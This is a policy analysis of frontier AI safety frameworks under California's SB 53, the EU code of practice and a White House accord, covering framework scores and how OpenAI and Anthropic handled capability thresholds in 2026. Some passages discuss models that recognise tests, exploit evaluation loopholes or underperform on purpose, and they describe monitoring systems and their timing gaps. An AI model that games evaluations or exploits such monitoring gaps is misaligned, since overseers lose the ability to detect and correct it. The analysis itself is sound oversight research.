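SB 53 doesn't require companies to follow any of the risk-management standards. But a large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards", according to the bill digest on Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation. Under the Act, the framework must also describe the company's approach to international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

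The NIST framework is an obvious national standard, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international one. The Partnership on AI's guidance, the Berkeley profile and the Frontier Model Forum's reports could contribute to industry consensus, although the Act doesn't name them or specify how much agreement counts as consensus. The duty covers only catastrophic risk, so a company could leave out the Partnership's guidelines on wages and environmental impact.

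Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, is large enough for the Act to apply. It could write that it "considers the NIST framework where relevant". This describes an approach, though in little detail, and would be hard to violate. If Larkfield instead cited Measure 1.3 and wrote that independent assessors would test every frontier model before release, it would have a legal duty to have them do so, even though the NIST framework is voluntary and lets a company use internal experts instead.

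California enforces a company's framework as written, so the company decides which parts of a standard become binding. A mapping can help it find the relevant clauses, but linking the framework to a stronger clause elsewhere doesn't strengthen the framework's wording.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic meets California's requirement with a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published shortly before the Act took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic says it will also use the framework to meet other regulatory requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary account of what the company considers best practice.

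Anthropic uses "catastrophic" differently in its compliance framework and its voluntary policy. The compliance framework has to cover risks as California defines them, starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Since its rewrite in February 2026, the voluntary policy has focused on far larger harms, such as threats to human existence. A cyberattack that killed 60 people by shutting down hospitals would be a catastrophe under the Act if a model carried it out without meaningful oversight, but it would fall well below the scale of harm in the voluntary policy. The compliance framework also covers more on cyberattacks because the voluntary policy has no specific threshold for them.

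Keeping the two documents separate lets Anthropic set ambitious goals in its voluntary policy without risking a penalty each time it misses one. With a single document, its lawyers would have good reason to remove any goal the company might not reach. Anthropic can also change the voluntary policy as its thinking develops, as it did several times in 2026, while its legal duties stay in one document.

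The drawback of keeping Anthropic's voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework is that the promises outsiders care about most may have no legal force. The voluntary policy contains the company's conditions for delaying a model and its rules for outside review. Unless the compliance framework repeats them, the Attorney General can't penalise violations of them as breaches of the framework. Readers also have to compare the two documents to find out which promises are enforceable.

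Before the Act took effect, Anthropic argued that it would stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". Less than two months later, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, not its legally required framework. California can hold a company to its current framework, but even if the promise had been there, the Act would have let Anthropic remove it by publishing the new version with a justification.

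The Act bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If Anthropic published a Risk Report that it knew to be false about such a risk, the state might be able to act even though the report comes from a voluntary policy. Breaking a promise may not violate this rule, because the company may have meant to keep the promise when it made it.

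### The EU's code of practice

The European Union gives legal weight to a voluntary code of practice by letting providers of general-purpose AI models use it to show that they meet the broad duties in the EU AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Providers that don't sign it must still meet these duties and show by other means that they do.

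The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, so they must assess manipulation even though OpenAI's tracked categories and Anthropic's thresholds omit it.

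A signatory to the European code writes a framework covering its risk levels, safeguards, security, internal responsibilities and the points at which it will test a model. It must define which risks are acceptable, and it may go ahead with a model only if it judges that the risks meet that definition. Anthropic has removed a broadly similar unilateral promise from its voluntary policy but remains a signatory to the code. Because Anthropic sets its own criteria, the code doesn't guarantee that it would stop at the same level of risk as under its earlier policy.

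For each model, the signatory also writes a safety and security model report, which describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The signatory normally sends the report to the Commission's AI Office, a regulator, before putting the model on the European market, and must update it if something undermines its reasoning. An Anthropic Risk Report has a similar purpose, but Anthropic may publish it months after the model's release.

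The code is also firmer on outside testing than Anthropic's policy. Signatories should use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable evaluators. The public may see less than the AI Office does, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

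Early signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to follow the Act.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models started a year later. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. For models already on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

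The Commission told signatories that during the first year it would work with those that had not fully complied, provided that they acted in good faith. That year is over, but the new powers are only four months old. Their effect will depend on how closely the AI Office questions the model reports, since a regulator that accepted every company's own definition of acceptable risk would add little to self-assessment.

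### The White House accord

The US federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement instead. President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed in later White House statements as SpaceX, its parent company) on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the accord's other title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

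Mascellino describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the findings and oversees any fixes. This resembles the three lines of defence in the Berkeley profile, with an outside auditor added.

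The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published a timetable after a meeting on 3 December, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

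An auditor hired by the end of December may not report for months, because the companies have no deadline for finishing an audit. The minimum standards the auditor needs to audit against are also due a month after the hiring date. If the companies write weak standards, an auditor could correctly find that the companies meet them and still leave a dangerous model in use.

The accord largely leaves it to its signatories to establish standards and best practices, which they agreed to meet regularly to do. The published timetable doesn't tie the controls to NIST, ISO or any other existing standard. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the "critical areas" the controls should monitor are still undefined, and that the companies and the task force will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's guidance on developer frameworks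 is therefore a likely starting point. The Forum's earlier survey found no agreement among companies on what to compare a model's risk with, so a common minimum might have to leave that question open.

Signatories to the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI face no legal penalty if they miss a deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard but finds that questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

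The accord could still gain legal force through Californian law. If six leading developers agree on minimum controls, those controls will closely resemble "industry-consensus best practices", and large developers will have to explain in their frameworks how they approach them. A company that then committed to an annual outside audit in its Californian framework would be legally bound to carry it out. The accord also says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations.

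| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for large companies | Signatories, for models with systemic risk | Six companies |
| What a company writes | Public framework and transparency reports | Framework and model reports for the AI Office | Roadmap and internal standards |
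| Outside checks | Company explains how it uses third parties | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | External auditor |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The company | The company, under the AI Office's supervision | The company |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | None |

### The dispute over "trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts prepared for the state in June 2025, based its principles on "trust but verify". SB 53 follows this approach by letting companies design their own safeguards and requiring them to disclose what they do. Critics doubt that the state can do enough verification.

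In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying it "does a little, not enough".

Legally enforcing companies' frameworks may also encourage companies to write vague ones. Suppose a developer promises that two outside laboratories will each spend 100 hours testing whether each frontier model can help with biological weapons. If one laboratory spends only 80 hours, the developer has broken its promise and could face a penalty. If it had instead promised to use outside expertise "as appropriate", it could skip outside testing and probably still comply. The specific promise therefore carries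 more legal risk, even if it leads to far more testing.

Companies do have reasons to be specific. Customers, employees and investors may trust a detailed framework more, and a company must address every subject the Act lists, though the Act sets no minimum quality for what it writes about each one. The law gives lawyers a new reason to prefer vague wording, but it can't be the only cause, because many of the voluntary documents used phrases such as "as appropriate" before California could enforce them.

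Defenders of SB 53 argue that better rules are hard to write now. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, call this an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may expose the public to serious harm. The law is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence while leaving companies some freedom to change their methods. Anthropic's trouble with its own fixed lists of safeguards gives some support to this argument.

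The defence is strongest for the parts of the law that don't depend on how a company words its framework. Even a developer with a vague framework must publish transparency reports, report critical incidents and tell the state about its internal assessments. Regulators could compare these across companies to learn, for example, which developers use outside evaluators. But a company that promises and does little testing will have little to disclose, so vague frameworks weaken the evidence the defenders rely on.

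The two sides also disagree about whether the state can already verify what companies claim. Singer and colleagues say the approach empowers government bodies to do so, while Americans for Responsible Innovation sees no systematic way to do it. The text of SB 53 fits the critics' description better, since the Attorney General can sue but the Act doesn't require routine inspections or independent audits. Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

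Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The report's argument may still be right, but these moves are a reason to look for support from people who neither work for the regulated companies nor run the reporting system.

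Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make. The state could give companies less reason to be vague without setting a limit on risk by, for instance, requiring each framework to state which tests the company will run, when, and what result would lead to stronger safeguards. Larkfield could still choose its own tests, but it could no longer just say "as appropriate". Companies would object that detailed tests go out of date, though the Act already lets them change a framework if they publish their reasons.

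From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on critical safety incidents. A short report could mean either that models had caused little serious harm or that most break-ins and near misses fell outside the definition.

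## Whether the documents are adequate and whether companies follow them

Whether a framework is adequate is a separate question from whether the company follows it. California's law addresses only the second, because it requires large developers to follow their frameworks but sets no minimum quality for them. Outsiders can judge a framework by reading it, but they have much less evidence of whether a company follows it, since most of the relevant decisions happen inside the company.

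### How twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk-management organisation, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks; analysing them and deciding which are acceptable; reducing them; and governance, meaning who makes and checks the decisions.

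Companies scored between 0%, for not mentioning the subject, and 100%, for meeting the highest standard, on each criterion. One researcher scored governance and another scored everything else, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. Companies got less credit for saying they "may" do something than for saying they will. The team ignored system cards and other publications because these may describe what a company did once, while a framework is a continuing commitment.

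| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
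| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best practice of any company on each criterion, combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

No company reached 50% in any area. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, so it doesn't reflect the February 2026 rewrite. G42 came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped write, a conflict of interest that the researchers disclose.

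Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but all twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. No company scored above 10% for open-ended testing meant to discover new kinds of risk, and the median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse either, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. With such a standard, Larkfield, the invented company, would have known at once whether it could launch its agent Heron. But a measurable standard isn't necessarily strict. The jailbreak that worked once in 200 attempts (0.5%) would have been allowed, even though attackers can keep trying. The scores are similarly limited, because the researchers could assess whether a framework describes a process but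 not whether the process works.

The last row of the table shows what a company would score if it copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where many of the provisions already exist. OpenAI has a board committee that can review management's decisions, G42 promises an annual external audit, and Anthropic has a senior officer responsible for its policy. Another company could adopt all of these without new research. In risk analysis, the combined score is only 39%, and SaferAI's researchers suggest that good methods may not exist yet.

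On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the researchers considered leaders in AI capability. Naver, for example, says it will evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. Leading developers could learn from such promises, but a company can make them more easily when its models are far from any dangerous threshold, because it doesn't expect to delay a valuable product to keep them.

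### Whether aviation is a fair comparison

The researchers call their criteria "aspirational", and one could object that the criteria judge a young industry by the practices of older ones. Airlines and nuclear operators developed their methods over decades, partly by studying accidents. AI developers have little comparable history and their products change within months, so a score of 34% might show only that the field is new.

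This objection is strongest for risk analysis. To get full marks there, a company would have to state the highest probability it would accept of a disaster of a given size. The Frontier Model Forum has pointed out that developers lack the failure records on which other industries base such figures. A company could raise its score without making anyone safer by publishing a number it had no good way to estimate.

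The objection is much weaker for governance, because a company doesn't need accident data to appoint a risk officer, give internal auditors access to its AI work or let outside testers publish freely. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Aviation is a reasonable source for the idea that the people who check a decision shouldn't report to the people who profit from it, though it may be the wrong source for a numerical limit on AI risk.

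The exact rankings deserve less weight than the gaps. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. AI Lab Watch counts a wider range of conduct, including safety research. SaferAI rewarded Meta for describing its threat scenarios in more detail and marked Google DeepMind down for vague wording.

Other critics think the frameworks address the wrong harms. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says that Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm current models can do, including through ordinary chatbot errors. People have already misused Claude for fraud and attempts to create malware. SaferAI's criteria wouldn't cover most of these harms, since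 they also concentrate on severe risks. A company could answer that it handles everyday harms under other policies, as Anthropic does, but then its framework covers only part of its safety work.

### Promises that became weaker

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them, and both lost points. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. The February draft also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability, and the final version left them out. xAI may have removed the thresholds to accommodate the model. The timing doesn't prove this, but the company gave outsiders no explanation that would rule it out.

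Google DeepMind's changes were less dramatic. Version 2.0 of its framework gave twice the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research. Version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". It also replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so readers can no longer tell who reviews a decision.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite removed a more important promise than either of these, but the company explained why at length. SaferAI's researchers cite this as evidence that companies can revise a framework openly. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. An explanation helps those people judge the company, but it doesn't restore the promises.

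### When the tests can't be trusted

Even a well-written threshold depends on tests that show when a model has crossed it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped produce, reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use or exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed.

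Companies can partly make up for this by acting even when they are unsure whether a model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues describe how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This approach works only if testers see some reason for doubt, and they might see none if a model performs badly on purpose.

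### What companies have admitted

Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company keeps the detailed promises it publishes, or whether a company that publishes little is doing careful work. Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, which may eventually help. For now, much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and listed four shortfalls. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage might have required an update. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the evaluations in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic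 judged that none of these shortfalls had posed more than minimal risk.

The missed deadline is probably the least important lapse. The missing techniques matter more, because testing without them can make a model look safer than it is. One of them, best-of-N, gives a model many attempts at a task and counts its best result, which is relevant because an attacker would have no reason to stop after one attempt. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but one who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰).

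Anthropic's remedies also show why compliance is hard to judge. The company changed its practice for one lapse by starting to track the gaps in its testing techniques, but it dealt with the other three largely by changing the policy. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months, clarified the passage on test tasks and dropped the fixed safety margin. Each change had a sensible reason, such as avoiding rushed tests. But a company that changes a rule after failing to meet it can later comply without behaving differently.

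Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, and other companies may have had similar lapses that they never reported. Anthropic later disclosed that classifiers had failed to cover contractors' chats for almost a year, a much more serious gap than a deadline missed by three days. Outsiders can sometimes spot a lapse without the company admitting it. For instance, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document much like a system card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

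### Who follows the Partnership on AI's guidance

It is harder to tell whether a provider follows the Partnership on AI's guidance, because a provider can do what it recommends without having read it. A company that hires red teams and publishes a system card might be following the guidance, its own framework, California's law or its competitors' example.

Staff from several leading developers helped write the guidance, but this doesn't show that their companies follow it, and the Partnership says that the text doesn't represent their organisations' views. Better evidence would be a provider's statement that it had used the guidance for a particular model, along with the list of guidelines it received and its response to each. The best evidence would be that the guidance had changed a decision, for example by leading a provider to postpone an open release.

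If a provider didn't mention the guidance, that alone would be little evidence that the provider hadn't used it, because users don't have to register and companies have more reason to name a document when a regulator or customer asks about it. But the Partnership would be unable to claim that its guidance had influenced that provider. The Berkeley profile has a similar problem, since its team tested it on finished models using only public information.

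### OpenAI in August 2026

In 2026 the frameworks faced harder tests than a late evaluation, because following them meant delaying valuable work. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches the Critical threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that threshold for hacking. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent.

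Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, which is mostly right. OpenAI had defined the threshold and the duty before Astra existed, so nobody had to invent a standard during a crisis. But the duty applies once a model "reaches" the threshold, and OpenAI used its own judgement in acting while it was still unsure whether Astra had. A company under more pressure could have carried on until its tests gave a firm answer without clearly breaking the rule.

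The pause delayed work on Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI said a significant number of the model's training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work was first in the queue.

By then OpenAI had also taken steps based mainly on its judgement at the time, which it didn't describe as requirements of the framework. It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, and it wanted stronger evidence that models were behaving as intended throughout training. OpenAI cited the Astra results and the breach at Hugging Face as its reasons, and said that it needed to go beyond the existing framework.

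*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also had not been monitoring the model involved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. In its own account, OpenAI said it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't monitored every run in which a model used tools.

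This looks more like a fault in the rules than a failure to follow them. OpenAI based its precautions on how dangerous it believed a model was, so one mistaken estimate left the model with too few precautions and nobody watching for signs of the mistake. Any framework built on capability thresholds shares this weakness. A company can reduce it by applying some protections to every capable model, including those it expects to be harmless.

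OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under these targets, a model could continue for up to an hour after the system first detected a problem, which is a long time for an agent that is good at hacking.

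Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen a method that used less, so this is some evidence that OpenAI takes the problem seriously. But OpenAI supplied nearly all the information about its response, and under the framework its leaders can reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group.

### Anthropic in November 2026

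Anthropic's test concerned its threshold for a doubled rate of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the company's changing position through the documents it filed before going public. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

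The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Including expectations is sensible, since benchmark results show faster research only after it has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration in time.

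Applying the written policy required judgement. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, according to Zinner. That is only 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and measurements of AI progress are unlikely to be so precise. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they hadn't.

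The November decision is harder for outsiders to check than the August one. METR could examine past data, but the November decision rests on forecasts, and Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from passing on its forecasts for future models. Anthropic says it removed information that could speed up other developers. This is a fair concern, particularly for a threshold about the speed of AI research, but readers have to take the central judgement on trust. Anthropic also made the announcement in a document for investors. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

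GovAI explains that crossing the threshold mainly commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It had already met one related goal. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target. The system had to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, and Anthropic itself assessed whether it did. The roadmap worked as it should in this case, since part of the protection was ready before the threshold required it.

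The decision has a less clear effect on Anthropic's promises to delay a model if its competitors are far behind or have much better protections. Those promises apply to models that have crossed the threshold. If the company has crossed it only because of expectations about future models, it could argue that the promises don't apply to any existing model.

On 30 November, Anthropic went further than its plan for the threshold, which doesn't include a pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause even when its policy didn't require it, and the July version of the policy was still in force on 2 December.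 Anthropic therefore seems to have paused on its own judgement, as OpenAI did when it halted training for two weeks.

The pause is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes do more than it has promised. It is weaker evidence for the policy, because Anthropic paused at its own discretion and can resume release the same way. Pausing general release also doesn't by itself keep Anthropic from using new models internally, where the dangers of automated AI research mainly arise.

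Anthropic may soon have a written rule for such cases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap includes a new policy framework on the pace of development, because rules about dangerous releases may not be enough. Outsiders could check the next pause against the framework if Anthropic specifies what would start and end a pause.
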